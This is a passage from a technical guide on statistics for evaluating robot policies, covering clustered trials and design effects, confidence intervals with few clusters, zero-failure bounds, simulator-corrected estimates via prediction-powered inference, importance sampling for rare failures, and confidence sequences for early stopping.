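If the total number of stage tests is fixed, testing the weaker stages more gives some extra precision. Benkamra, Terbeche and Tlemcani (2012), in *An allocation scheme for estimating the reliability of a parallel-series system*, derive the split that minimises the variance of the estimated system reliability when the total number of tests is large. For a plain series system, their rule makes the number of tests of each stage proportional to √((1 − q)/q), where q is the stage's success rate. If grasping succeeds 80% of the time and carrying and placing 95% each, the rule splits 150 tests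 into about 78, 36 and 36, which gives the same precision as 174 tests split equally.

The success rates aren't known in advance, so Benkamra and colleagues first run a small number of pilot tests, roughly the square root of the total budget, and use the results to allocate the rest. This can give a high upper bound for a very reliable robot. A stage that passes all of its 12 pilot tests has an estimated failure rate of zero, so the rule gives it no further tests. If the other stages also pass all their tests, those 12 tests determine the Buehler limit, and the upper bound on the system's failure rate is 22%. A team that expects no failures can get the lowest upper bound by testing every stage equally often.

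Full runs are still necessary to check that the stage rates apply to the whole task, and this check can take many runs. Suppose the three-stage robot, with its predicted success rate of 88.5%, succeeds in 38 of 50 full runs (76%). The horizon residual is ln(0.885/0.76) = 0.15. Peng and colleagues' variance formula, which adds a term for the full runs to those for the stages, gives a 95% interval of −0.03 to 0.34. This includes zero, so the shortfall of 12 percentage points could be due to chance. With 152 successes in 200 runs, the interval would be 0.03 to 0.28, which rules out an exact match between the predicted and actual success rates. But those 200 runs alone would give an interval of 19% to 30% for the failure rate, so the tester would no longer need the stage tests to estimate it.

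Stage tests are most useful when full runs are dangerous or very expensive, or when only one part of the robot has changed. If a team retrains the grasping policy, it can run 50 new grasping tests and keep its earlier results for carrying and placing. But it has to check that the new policy leaves the cup in the gripper at the same angles as the old one, because otherwise the earlier placing tests no longer apply.

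## How should the interval change when trials are correlated?

Ten trials with one wine glass provide less information about a robot's failure rate than ten trials with ten different objects. If the glass is slippery, the robot will probably fail with it repeatedly, and the tester will learn mostly about that glass. Formulas for independent trials don't account for this correlation, so they usually give intervals that are too narrow.

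Ignoring correlation can make an interval much too narrow. *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested robot policies in simulation after altering the robot's cameras, calibration and other hardware. At the middle level of severity, eight policies succeeded in 76.7% of 168,000 episodes. Treating the episodes as independent gives a 95% interval of 76.5% to 76.9%. But the episodes came from only 40 tasks, and an interval that allows for this runs from 74.2% to 78.9%, about twelve times as wide.

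### What robot trials share

A cluster is a group of trials that share a factor affecting their outcomes, such as a task, an object or a starting layout. *JustRUA* (2026), a study of AI agents that control robots, found that a task's score on a single layout did not reliably predict its score in general. Its evaluation set therefore uses four layouts for each of the 23 least reliable tasks and one for each of the other 19. The overall score from these 111 episodes varied less than the score from running every task three times, which takes 126 episodes.

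The person who sets up the trial can also affect the result. Yakefu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *RoboChallenge*, run an online service that tests policies on ten physical robots. In their experience, a measured success rate can swing between 0% and 100% with the same task, model and set of objects. They compared three kinds of tester on two tasks:

- Experienced testers had collected the training data and tried to reproduce its starting positions.
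- Newcomers had only the written task instructions, and their results were less stable.
- The model's own developers tried to get a good score, and they did get better results. They found positions of a box where the robot tended to succeed and kept using them, while appearing to place it at random.

Yakefu and colleagues now show testers a reference photograph over the live camera image so they can match the starting scene. They report more stable results with this method than with experienced testers, but note that trials may still be correlated through shared conditions such as the time of day.

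Trials in the same session share the robot's state of repair, the lighting and the temperature of its motors. Telrandhe and Sharma ran their cube-moving robot in five sessions of about ten minutes each. Success rates were 81%, 75% and 80% in the three sessions with one retry rule, and 71% and 60% in the two with another. With about 16 attempts per session, chance alone would typically shift a session's rate by 10 to 12 percentage points, so these figures show no clear session effect, but five sessions are too few to rule one out. Five of the six human interventions under the second rule were in a single session, and the researchers had to re-seat the robot's wrist after the first two sessions.

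Telrandhe and Sharma had too few sessions to use a better method, so they calculated Wilson intervals over attempts and called them optimistic. Every session under the first rule had a higher success rate than every session under the second. But there are only ten ways to divide five sessions into groups of three and two, so a one-sided test that shuffles whole sessions can't give a p-value below 0.1.

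When a robot works without resets, problems in one job can also carry over to the next. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), which describes a simulator for industrial robots that work for hours at a time, notes that the state in which one job leaves the scene can make the outcomes of successive jobs dependent. For example, a dropped part that blocks a conveyor could cause the next ten jobs to fail.

### The design effect

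The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the correlation between the outcomes of two trials in the same cluster, such as two trials with the same object. If a robot fails 10% of the time overall and ρ is 0.3, then after one failure with an object, another trial with that object fails with probability 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 37%. If ρ is 0, the probability stays at 10%, and if ρ is 1, all trials with a given object have the same outcome.

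In a test with m trials per cluster, every trial is correlated with m − 1 others. Clustering therefore multiplies the variance of the observed failure rate by

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

This factor is called the design effect. Dividing the number of trials by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent trials that would give the same precision.

Suppose the cup robot fails in 10 of 100 trials, with ten trials on each of ten objects. It fails six times with a wine glass, twice with a teacup, once each with two mugs, and never with the other six objects. A standard estimate of the intraclass correlation is

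ρ = (B − W)/(B + (m − 1)W),

where B is m times the variance of the objects' failure rates and W is the average variance of the outcomes within an object. Here B is 0.356 and W is 0.064, so ρ is about 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, and the effective sample size is 100/3.7 = 27. With 27 in place of 100, the Wilson interval grows from 5.5%–17.4% to 3.3%–26.7%.

Adding objects helps much more than repeating trials with the same ones. The table shows the effective sample size of 100 trials when ρ is 0.3.

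| Objects | Trials per object | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 6.7 | 15 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.7 | 27 |
| 20 | 5 | 2.2 | 45 |
| 50 | 2 | 1.3 | 77 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.0 | 100 |

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), a study of how people rate AI systems, uses the same variance formula to show that one cluster can never provide more information than 1/ρ independent observations, however many trials it contains. With ρ at 0.3, it takes 21 trials with one object to match three independent trials, and no number of trials with that object can match four.

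A small correlation can matter as much as a large one if the clusters are big. The wider interval in Cui and colleagues' data implies a design effect of about 135, so the 168,000 episodes carried as much information as roughly 1,200 independent ones. With about 4,200 episodes per task, a within-task correlation of only 0.03 is enough to produce a design effect of that size.

If some objects get more trials than others and ρ is positive, using the average cluster size understates how much the correlation widens the interval. Noonan (2026), in *The Exceedance Design Effect*, replaces m with the sum of the squared cluster sizes divided by the total number of trials. If a tester ran 55 trials with one mug and five with each of nine other objects, the average cluster size would be 10, but the replacement value would be 32.5. At a correlation of 0.3, those 100 trials would give less information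 than ten independent ones.

The correlation also depends on which outcome the tester counts. Robot benchmarks often record a progress score and then call a trial a failure if the score falls below some threshold. Noonan shows that scores can be uncorrelated within clusters even though passes and failures are correlated. In a set of 11,873 reading-comprehension questions grouped by paragraph, a language model's scores had an estimated correlation of about zero, but the correlation was 0.064 for whether a score was in the top 10%. A tester should therefore estimate ρ from passes and failures, separately for each kind of failure, because the correlation for dropped cups, for instance, may be very different from that for late deliveries.

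### Intervals for clustered trials

The next table applies several methods to the cup robot's 10 failures in 100 trials.

| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Wilson, treating trials as independent | 5.5% to 17.4% |
| Wilson, effective size 27 | 3.3% to 26.7% |
| Clopper–Pearson, adjusted effective size 21 | 1.3% to 31.1% |
| t interval on the ten objects' failure rates | −3.5% to 23.5% |
| Cluster-robust standard error | −1.7% to 21.7% |
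| Cluster bootstrap | 1% to 23% |
| Wild cluster bootstrap | 0% to 23.3% |
| Beta-binomial likelihood | 3.1% to 27.6% |

**Effective sample size.** The tester can put the effective sample size into an ordinary binomial formula. *A note on Wilson coverage intervals for proportions estimated from complex samples* does this for the Wilson interval. *Confidence intervals for proportions with small expected number of positive counts* (Korn and Graubard, 1998) proposes a similar change to the Clopper–Pearson interval for surveys with few positive answers. Its method also shrinks the effective size to allow for the uncertainty in a variance estimated from few clusters. With ten objects, this reduces the effective size from 27 to about 21. The tester then enters 2.1 failures in 21 trials, which works because the Beta formula for Clopper–Pearson accepts fractions. The resulting interval no longer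 has an exact guarantee, because the effective size is itself an estimate.

To calculate a t interval, the tester finds the failure rate for each object and treats the ten rates as ten measurements. Their mean is 10% and their standard deviation is 18.9%, so the standard error is 18.9%/√10 = 6.0%. The half-width is the standard error times 2.26, a value from the t distribution with nine degrees of freedom. The tester doesn't need to estimate ρ, but the interval can go below zero, as the Wald interval can.

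This method is very sensitive to chance when there are only two or three clusters. For Telrandhe and Sharma's three sessions under the first rule, the t interval for the success rate is 71% to 87%, narrower than their Wilson interval of 65% to 88%, because the sessions happened to be similar. The t interval can also be very wide. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) trained a phone-packaging policy on up to 96 robots and reported 98.3% success in 120 trials, split equally between two other robots. With two clusters, the t multiplier is 12.7. If both failures were on the same robot, the t interval for the failure rate would extend up to 23%, compared with an observed rate of 1.7%.

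Statistical packages can calculate a **cluster-robust standard error**, which allows any pattern of correlation within clusters. With equal cluster sizes and the usual correction for few clusters, it equals the 6.0% used in the t interval. Many packages then multiply it by 1.96 instead of 2.26, which makes the interval too narrow when there are few clusters. The main advantage of this method is that it also works in regression models, for example to separate the effects of lighting and object weight.

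The **cluster bootstrap** draws ten objects at random from the ten tested, with replacement, keeps all the trials for each object drawn, and recalculates the failure rate. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the recalculated rates is the interval. Some draws leave out the wine glass, while others include it three or four times. Gao and colleagues recommend resampling by task, run or site, and point out that a 1,000-step episode still counts as one trial.

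Resampling at the wrong level can create false findings. *When Delay Meets Drift* (2026) tested how time delays and angular shifts jointly affect robot policies on ten tasks with 20 starting states each. Six combinations of delay and shift had a statistically significant positive interaction whether individual episodes or whole tasks were resampled. A small negative interaction was significant only when individual episodes were resampled. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026), a study of a learned simulator for a four-legged robot, corrected an earlier analysis that had resampled combinations of trajectory and training run. The earlier intervals were all too narrow, because retraining a model doesn't produce a new trajectory to test it on.

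The **wild cluster bootstrap** tests one candidate failure rate at a time. To test 20%, it subtracts 20% from each of the ten objects' failure rates and flips the signs of the differences at random. If the actual average difference is larger in absolute value than at least 95% of the averages after flipping, 20% lies outside the interval. Ten objects allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sign patterns, so a computer can check them all. Four clusters allow only 16, so the smallest two-sided p-value is 1/8, as Singh notes. Five clusters give 1/16, which is still above 5%, so the method needs at least six clusters for a 95% interval.

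The beta-binomial model assumes that each object has its own failure rate, drawn from a Beta distribution, and the tester estimates the distribution's mean and spread together. The best fit to the data is close to Beta(0.3, 2.7), which has a mean of 10% and an intraclass correlation of 0.25. The interval in the table contains every average failure rate that fits the data nearly as well as 10%. It can't go below zero, and it extends further above 10% than below, as it should. Its weakness is that it relies on the failure rates following a Beta distribution, and ten objects are too few to check that.

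**Hierarchical Bayesian models** add priors for the average failure rate and for how much the rate varies between objects. They can include several kinds of cluster, such as objects, robots and sessions, and they give better estimates for individual objects. For example, if the objects' failure rates follow a Beta(0.3, 2.7) distribution, the estimated rate for the wine glass is 48% instead of the observed 60%, and the estimate for each object without a failure is 2% instead of 0%. With ten objects, the prior for the variation between them can greatly affect the interval's upper end.

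### Coverage with 5 to 20 clusters

Most of these methods are reliable with many clusters, but robot tests often have ten or fewer. For example, suppose 20% of objects are hard, and the robot fails with them half the time and never fails with the rest. The average failure rate is 10% and the intraclass correlation is 0.44. For campaigns with ten trials per object, the table gives the share in which a nominal 95% interval contains the 10% average.

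| Objects | Wilson, trials treated as independent | t interval | Wilson, effective size from the true correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 49% | 67% | 96% |
| 10 | 59% | 84% | 96% |
| 20 | 62% | 90% | 95% |

Running more trials per object would not fix the t interval. With five objects, there is a 33% chance that none is hard, in which case the robot never fails and the interval shrinks to the single point 0%. With ten objects, this happens in 11% of campaigns. If just one object is hard and the robot fails with it only two or three times, both the average and the spread come out too low, and the interval ends below 10%. Nearly all the misses therefore make the robot look too reliable. Cluster-robust standard errors and the cluster bootstrap also give an interval of zero width when there are no failures.

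The last column does better because it uses the true correlation, which a tester normally doesn't know. A rough guess can be good enough. With ten objects, coverage is 94% if the tester assumes a correlation of 0.3, but only 80% if the tester assumes 0.2. Testers can get a reasonable value from earlier tests of similar robots, and guessing too high is safer than guessing too low.

Most published simulations come from medicine, where researchers assign whole hospitals or villages to a treatment. *Handling incomplete outcomes and covariates in cluster-randomized trials* (2024) found that, with ten clusters, coverage was 1 to 3 percentage points too low even for its own proposed methods. *Leveraging baseline covariates to analyze small cluster-randomized trials* (2022) simulated rare yes-or-no outcomes, which are closer to robot failures. Coverage of uncorrected cluster-robust intervals could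 fall below 95% even with 30 clusters. A standard small-sample correction generally restored coverage, although coverage was still slightly low in some cases with six clusters.

These results look better than the 67% and 84% in the table, but they aren't directly comparable because the medical simulations compare two groups of clusters and don't concentrate all the failures in a few clusters. *Sample size determination for external pilot cluster randomised trials* uses a t distribution to allow for few clusters and warns that its method is unsuitable for proportions near 0 or 1. It adds that nobody had tested the alternatives in its accompanying software on clustered data. More complex models need more clusters. *Estimating adjusted prevalence ratio in clustered cross-sectional epidemiological data* recommends a logistic model with random effects, a relative of the beta-binomial, when there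 are at least 30 clusters of ten or more observations.

Cui and colleagues acknowledge the same problem. Each of their four task suites has ten tasks, and they say the coverage of their bootstrap intervals is not established with so few tasks. Their interval of 74.2% to 78.9% is much more believable than the one calculated as if episodes were independent, but it may still be too narrow.

When a robot fails rarely and its trials fall into 5 to 20 clusters, the best choice is usually a Clopper–Pearson or Wilson interval with an effective sample size. The tester should calculate that size from a cautiously high estimate of the within-cluster correlation based on earlier data, or from the new data's estimate if it is higher. The t interval is reasonable when failures are common and occur in most clusters.

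### When no trial fails

A run with no failures gives no information about the intraclass correlation. If the cup robot succeeds in all 100 trials with ten objects, every object has an observed failure rate of 0%, and B and W in the formula for ρ are both zero. The robot may be reliable with all objects, or the tester may have happened to choose ten easy ones.

The tester can still find an upper bound that holds for any correlation, as long as the ten objects are a random sample of the objects the robot will handle. The tester counts each object as a single trial, which fails if the robot fails at least once in its ten attempts with that object. If none of the ten trials fails, the 95% upper bound on the share of objects that would fail is 25.9%. The average failure rate per attempt can't be higher than that share, because a single failed attempt is enough to count the object as a failure.

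No upper bound below 25.9% would be safe in every case. If the robot always failed with 25.9% of objects and never with the others, there would be a 5% chance that ten randomly chosen objects included none that it fails with. A tester who makes an assumption about the correlation can claim a tighter bound, as the next table shows.

| Assumption about the objects | 95% upper bound after 100 clean trials |
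|---|---|
| All trials are independent | 3.0% |
| Beta-binomial model, correlation 0.3 | 6.8% |
| Effective sample size, correlation 0.3 | 10.5% |
| Hard objects fail half the time, the others never | 13.0% |
| No assumption about the correlation | 25.9% |

The data can't show which of these assumptions is right. Someone who claims 3% needs other evidence that the robot handles all objects equally well, and without it should claim 26%. Another 100 trials with the same ten objects would leave the 26% bound unchanged, but ten trials with each of ten new objects would lower it to 14%. Just one trial with each new object, ten in total, would also lower it to 14% if the tester counted only the first trial with each of the original ten.

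### Fixed tasks or a sample of tasks?

All the clustered intervals so far treat the tested objects as a sample from a larger population. Some testers object that the tested objects can be the only ones of interest. A benchmark has a fixed list of tasks, and a factory robot may handle the same ten parts for years. Differences between the objects then add no sampling error, because the next campaign will use the same objects.

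For fixed objects, the interval is narrower than for independent trials, because the only uncertainty is how often the robot fails with each object, and the tester gives each one exactly ten trials. In the example with 10 failures, the 100 trials are about as precise as 140 independent ones. The Wilson interval for the average failure rate over these ten objects is 6.0% to 16.1%, compared with 3.3% to 26.7% for objects of this kind in general.

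A good argument against resampling tasks is that researchers rarely choose them at random. They pick tasks that are interesting, that the simulator supports, or that earlier papers used. Ten hand-picked tasks don't represent a well-defined population, so it is hard to say what an interval from resampling them describes. Cui and colleagues resample tasks for their intervals, but say that the resulting rankings describe "these 10 tasks". *JustRUA* presents its evaluation set as a tool for comparing designs under fixed conditions, not as a replacement for the full evaluation.

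The argument for resampling tasks is that readers seldom care about the benchmark's own tasks. They want to know whether a policy will work with their cups in their kitchen. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), which develops statistical tests for comparing robot policies, defines the goal of an evaluation as performance over a distribution of environments. An interval for fixed tasks leaves out the largest source of uncertainty about that performance, which is the variation between tasks. Resampling the tasks includes this variation. If the tasks were hand-picked rather than randomly sampled, the resampling interval still omits the error from hand-picking, but it will usually reflect the total uncertainty better than the fixed-task interval.

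The choice of interval should depend on the claim being made. A factory that will only ever give the robot these ten parts can use the fixed-object interval. A company that sells household robots can't, because its customers own cups that weren't tested. The same reasoning applies to robots, operators and sessions. An owner who has bought one robot can treat it as fixed, but a manufacturer that tests two robots and sells thousands should treat those two as a sample of all the robots it sells.

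### Pairing makes comparisons more precise

Shared conditions make a single failure rate harder to estimate, but they can make it easier to compare two policies. If both policies attempt the same layouts with the same objects, a slippery glass raises both failure rates, and its effect largely cancels out of the difference between them.

Gao and colleagues calculate that it takes about 356 independent trials of each policy to distinguish success rates of 60% and 70%, with a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. When both policies are tried on the same layouts, they suggest McNemar's test, which uses only the layouts where exactly one policy succeeds. If the better policy alone succeeds on 15% of layouts and the worse one alone on 5%, about 155 layouts are enough, or 310 trials instead of 712. Pairing would not reduce the number of trials if the two policies'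 outcomes on a layout were unrelated.

When policies are tested on the same tasks, a cluster bootstrap that compares them has to preserve that pairing. In each repetition, Cui and colleagues use the same randomly drawn tasks for every policy. On one suite, the policy π0.5 came first in 99% of repetitions, but in only 83% when they drew tasks separately for each policy. The figure fell because separate draws could give one policy easy tasks and another hard ones, which never happened in the experiment. *RoboRecover* (2026), a benchmark of how well robots recover from mistakes, also resamples two policies' results together when comparing them.

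Some statistical tests require independent results for each policy. When every policy attempts every layout, *Beyond Binary Success* suggests choosing one policy at random for each layout and ignoring the others' results. This makes the test valid but loses the benefit of pairing and much of the data. With 100 layouts and two policies, only about 50 of each policy's 100 results remain.

Pairing also protects against a biased tester. Yakefu and colleagues propose a protocol in which the tester sets up the scene before the system picks a policy at random, without revealing which one. The tester may still choose easy positions for the box, but can't reserve them for a favourite policy. Both success rates may therefore be too high, but the ranking of the two policies remains fair.

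A paired comparison still depends on which tasks the test includes. In Cui and colleagues' test, π0.5 had the highest success rate on the suite with the longest tasks, but it stayed first in only 65% of repetitions, and they could not statistically separate it from five other policies. Each policy attempted thousands of episodes in that suite, so the uncertainty came mainly from having only ten tasks.

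## Can simulation or early stopping save real trials?

Simulation and early stopping can both save real trials, mainly for robots that fail fairly often. In one set of tests, simulation replaced up to about a quarter of the hardware trials. In another, early stopping saved 25% to 43% of the trials planned for deciding which of two policies was better. Neither helps much in showing that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 attempts. The methods below assume independent trials, so correlated trials need wider intervals here too.

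### Correcting a simulator with paired trials

A simulator can run the cup robot thousands of times overnight, but the simulated failure rate may differ from the real one. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) estimates the difference from a small number of paired trials, in which the tester runs the real robot and the simulator from the same starting conditions. Write Y for the real outcome and f for the simulated outcome, with 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. With n paired trials and N further simulated trials, the estimated failure rate is

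(average of f over the N simulated trials) + (average of Y − f over the n pairs).

The second term is the rectifier. If the simulator makes the failure rate four percentage points too low, the rectifier adds about four points. The estimate is therefore right on average however bad the simulator is, provided that the pairs and the further simulated trials come from the same mix of conditions. Its variance is

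Var(Y − f)/n + Var(f)/N.

More simulation can make the second part as small as the tester likes, but only more real trials can reduce the first.

Suppose the cup robot makes 50 paired trials with these results.

| | Simulator fails | Simulator succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot fails** | 8 | 4 |
| **Robot succeeds** | 2 | 36 |

In the 50 paired trials, the robot failed 12 times (24%) and the simulator 10 times (20%), so the rectifier is +4 points. If the simulator also fails in 180 of 1,000 further trials (18%), the estimated failure rate is 22%. The difference Y − f is 1 in four pairs, −1 in two and 0 in the rest, so its variance is 0.118. The variance of the estimate is 0.118/50 + 0.148/1,000 = 0.0025, so its standard error is 5.0 points. The 50 real trials alone would give a standard error of 6.0 points, and matching the precision of the PPI estimate without simulation would take about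 73 real trials.

The number of real trials saved depends on how well the simulator predicts individual trials. If the real outcome Y and the simulated outcome f have the same variance and correlation ρ, the variance of Y − f is 2(1 − ρ) times the variance of Y. Simulation therefore helps only if ρ exceeds 0.5, and in the example it is 0.66.

PPI saves real trials only if the simulator helps predict which of a policy's trials fail, and a high correlation between average success rates doesn't show that it does. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) used a video-generating model to predict the results of six policies in the same 90 sessions. Predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.983 across the six policies, so the model is useful for ranking them. But a simulator could match each policy's failure rate exactly and still be no better than chance at predicting which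 trials fail. Within each policy, its predictions would then have zero correlation with the real outcomes, and PPI would save no trials.

PPI also can't lower the bound after a run without failures. Suppose the cup robot succeeds in all 50 paired trials, both in reality and in simulation, and then in 10,000 further simulated trials. Every observed difference is zero, so the variance formula gives a standard error of zero, the same fault as in the Wald interval. But the real robot may fail in ways the simulator never reproduces, such as a gripper pad peeling off. After 50 clean trials, such failures could still occur in up to 5.8% of deliveries, the same bound as from the real trials alone.

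### A quarter fewer hardware trials

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tested PPI on a robot arm that picks up objects and puts them on a plate or in a box. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single photograph. The additional simulated trials used up to about 2,100 objects from an existing library. They evaluated two policies, one trained only to place a tomato on a plate and the other π0, a general-purpose policy that they had trained further on seven objects.

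To make the simulated outcomes more predictive, they gave the policy the same random seed in both settings and averaged each simulated result over 20 starting positions within a two-centimetre square. They then drew 60 random pairs, repeated this 100 times, and compared the resulting 90% confidence intervals with intervals from real trials alone.

| Policy and starting positions | Correlation | Variance of real scores | Variance of differences | Hardware trials saved |
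|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy, five positions | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| π0, four positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| π0, three positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

For the tomato policy, the interval for the average score shrank from 0.187 to 0.160. The ratio of the variances, 0.054/0.104, suggests a larger saving, with about half the real trials being enough. The interval shrank less than this because Badithela and colleagues used intervals that guarantee coverage with any number of trials, and these have to allow for the wider range of values that corrected scores can take.

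The last two rows come from the same policy and simulator. The only change was to leave out the fourth starting position, which was difficult both in reality and in simulation. At the other three, the robot's average score was 0.98, and the simulator couldn't predict its few mistakes. The variance was 0.029 for the differences and 0.014 for the real scores, so 60 pairs and unlimited simulation would give about the same precision as 29 real trials. A tester with 60 real trials would do better to ignore the simulator. This will often be true for highly reliable robots, because their scores have little variation for a simulator to predict.

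The tester can reduce the loss by multiplying the simulated outcomes by a factor that suits the correlation, a technique called control variates. With the ideal factor and unlimited simulation, the variance is 1 − ρ² times that of real trials alone, so a correlation of 0.3 would save 9% of trials and a correlation of zero would leave the number of trials unchanged. However, the tester has to estimate both the factor and the variance from the same few pairs. When Badithela and colleagues tried such a method, its coverage appeared to get worse as they added simulated trials.

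The study's intervals are for the average score rather than the failure rate, because the scores were graded, with 0.5 for a successful grasp, for example. The library objects may also have been a different mix from the real ones. In the test with four starting positions, π0's average simulated score was 0.82 with the paired objects but 0.77 with the library objects. If the library objects were harder, the PPI estimate is too low, and the rectifier can't correct this because it only compares real and simulated results for the same objects.

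### Searching for rare failures

Engineers can also use a simulator to search for conditions in which the robot fails. One approach, falsification, searches for individual failures for engineers to fix. But the share of simulated runs that fail depends on how strongly the search targets failures, so it isn't the robot's failure rate.

Importance sampling turns such a search into an estimate. The tester deliberately runs more trials in difficult conditions, then gives each trial the weight

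w = p/q,

where p is the probability of its conditions in normal use and q is their probability in the test. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) uses this standard formula for rare failures in expensive computer models. The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failed trials, divided by the number of trials.

Suppose 1% of deliveries involve a wet glass. A tester runs 1,000 simulated deliveries, half of them with wet glasses. The robot fails in 100 of the wet-glass deliveries and in none of the others, so the unweighted failure rate is 10%. Each wet-glass trial has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the weighted estimate is 100 × 0.02/1,000 = 0.2%. Its standard error is about 0.02 percentage points, and ordinary sampling would need more than 50,000 simulated deliveries to match that precision.

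That standard error is reliable only if the tester has found all the important kinds of failure. If one of the 500 dry deliveries had failed, its weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98 would have doubled the estimate to 0.4% and raised the standard error tenfold. With no failures in 500 dry deliveries, the 95% upper bound on their failure rate is 0.6%, three times the estimate for all deliveries.

Adaptive methods use early results to choose where to sample next. The cross-entropy method, for example, starts with mild failures and moves in steps towards conditions that produce rarer ones. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) notes that the method's estimates become less stable when failures occur in several separate sets of conditions, such as wet glasses and dim light. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability*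 (2025) proposes a mixture of sampling distributions for this problem and reports accurate estimates of failure probabilities from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 in numerical examples.

The weights require known sampling probabilities, which many search programs don't provide. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) avoids this problem by fixing its model of where failures are likely before the evaluation starts and recording the probability of every scene it samples. It applied the method to about 120,000 simulated episodes of a four-legged robot in each configuration, and to 50 episodes on a physical robot. The weights of the 50 episodes were so unequal that their effective sample size was only 12.4.

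When all the trials are simulated, they estimate the failure rate of the simulated robot. The weights correct for how often wet glasses appear, but not for errors in how the simulator models the robot's grip on them. If the real robot fails with 40% of wet glasses instead of the simulated 20%, a million more simulated runs would only narrow the interval around the wrong value. The weights also depend on the 1% figure, which could be different in another customer's kitchen.

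A search is therefore most useful for choosing which real trials to run. Suppose 1% of deliveries involve a wet glass, and the real robot fails in 10 of 50 trials with one. The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the failure rate in that condition is 10% to 34%, so wet glasses cause failures in 0.10% to 0.34% of all deliveries. Fifty ordinary deliveries would probably have included no wet glass. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) develops a related method for physical robots that chooses camera positions, table heights and object positions within a budget of 100 trials. If the method chooses some conditions more often than they occur in use, the raw failure rate again needs correcting.

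### Stopping as soon as the result looks good

A tester can also save trials by stopping as soon as the result is clear. However, this makes an ordinary 95% confidence interval miss the true failure rate more often, because its 95% coverage applies when the number of trials is fixed in advance.

The customer in the earlier example accepts a robot only if the one-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson bound on its failure rate is below 20%. This time the manufacturer calculates the bound after every trial, stops as soon as it is below 20%, and gives up after 50 trials. The table shows how often the customer would accept a robot whose true failure rate is 20%.

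| Trial at which testing stops | Failures so far | Probability of stopping here | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0 | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| 22 | 1 | 2.6% | 7.0% |
| 30 | 2 | 1.6% | 8.6% |
| 37 | 3 | 1.3% | 9.8% |
| 44 | 4 | 1.0% | 10.8% |
| 50 | 5 | 1.0% | 11.8% |

For example, testing stops at trial 22 only if the robot has failed exactly once, and within the first 14 trials, because 14 successes in a row would already have ended testing. This has probability 14 × 0.2 × 0.8²¹ = 2.6%. In total, the customer accepts the robot in 11.8% of campaigns, compared with 4.8% if the manufacturer checks the bound only once, after trial 50. With no limit on the number of trials, the robot would be certain to pass eventually.

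The observed failure rate is also misleading. Every accepted robot in the table has an observed rate of 10% or less, which is at most half the true rate.

Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, found the same problem in simulations of policy comparisons. When they repeated a standard fixed-sample test after every trial, the test too often indicated that one of two equally good policies was better.

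A tester who needs only a few checks can plan them in advance and apply the Bonferroni correction, which for five checks means using a 99% bound each time.

### Intervals that stay valid whenever testing stops

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each trial, with at least a 95% probability that all of them contain the true failure rate. The tester can therefore check the results at any time, stop for any reason, or add trials beyond the original plan.

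One way to construct a confidence sequence is to bet against every possible failure rate. For each candidate rate p₀, the tester starts with an imaginary capital of 1. Before each trial, the tester chooses a forecast q of the failure rate, using only information available at that point. If the robot fails, the capital is multiplied by q/p₀. If it succeeds, the factor is (1 − q)/(1 − p₀). When p₀ is the true failure rate, the average factor is

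p₀ · q/p₀ + (1 − p₀) · (1 − q)/(1 − p₀) = 1,

so no forecast can make the capital grow on average. A result called Ville's inequality then limits the probability that the capital ever reaches 20 to 1 in 20. After each trial, the interval contains all the candidates whose capital is below 20.

A simple forecast is (failures + 1)/(trials + 2), the posterior mean failure rate under a uniform prior. If the cup robot never fails, the capital for a candidate rate of 20% is 0.85 after 10 trials, 4.1 after 20 and 21.5 after 29. The confidence sequence therefore excludes 20% after 29 trials without a failure, whereas the two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval excludes it after 17.

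The next table shows the cost in width, in percentage points, when the robot fails in 10% of trials.

| Failures | Clopper–Pearson width | Confidence sequence | Its width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in 20 | 30.5 | 0.4% to 41.0% | 40.7 |
| 10 in 100 | 12.7 | 2.9% to 22.8% | 19.9 |
| 30 in 300 | 7.1 | 5.0% to 17.1% | 12.1 |

With this forecast, the confidence sequence is a third wider than a Clopper–Pearson interval after 20 trials and 70% wider after 300. At 300 trials, it is about as wide as a Clopper–Pearson interval from a little over 100 trials. A team that knows it will run exactly 300 trials is therefore better off with an ordinary interval.

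Better forecasts give narrower intervals. If a simulator predicts a failure rate of 5% and the tester uses that forecast throughout, the sequence excludes 20% after 18 straight successes instead of 29. If the simulator wrongly predicts 40%, each success reduces the capital and the interval stays wide, but it is still valid because the game is fair whatever the forecast. *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (Chen and Weng, 2026) proves that the intervals remain valid for a method that combines several simulators and gives more weight to those that have best predicted the real results so far. The method needs no paired trials, unlike PPI.

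The choice of bet also determines how failures affect the sequence. A tester who always forecasts a failure rate of zero would exclude a rate of 20% after 14 clean trials, as quickly as the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound. But a single failure would reduce the capital to zero, and the tester could then never exclude any candidate.

### Comparing two policies with fewer trials

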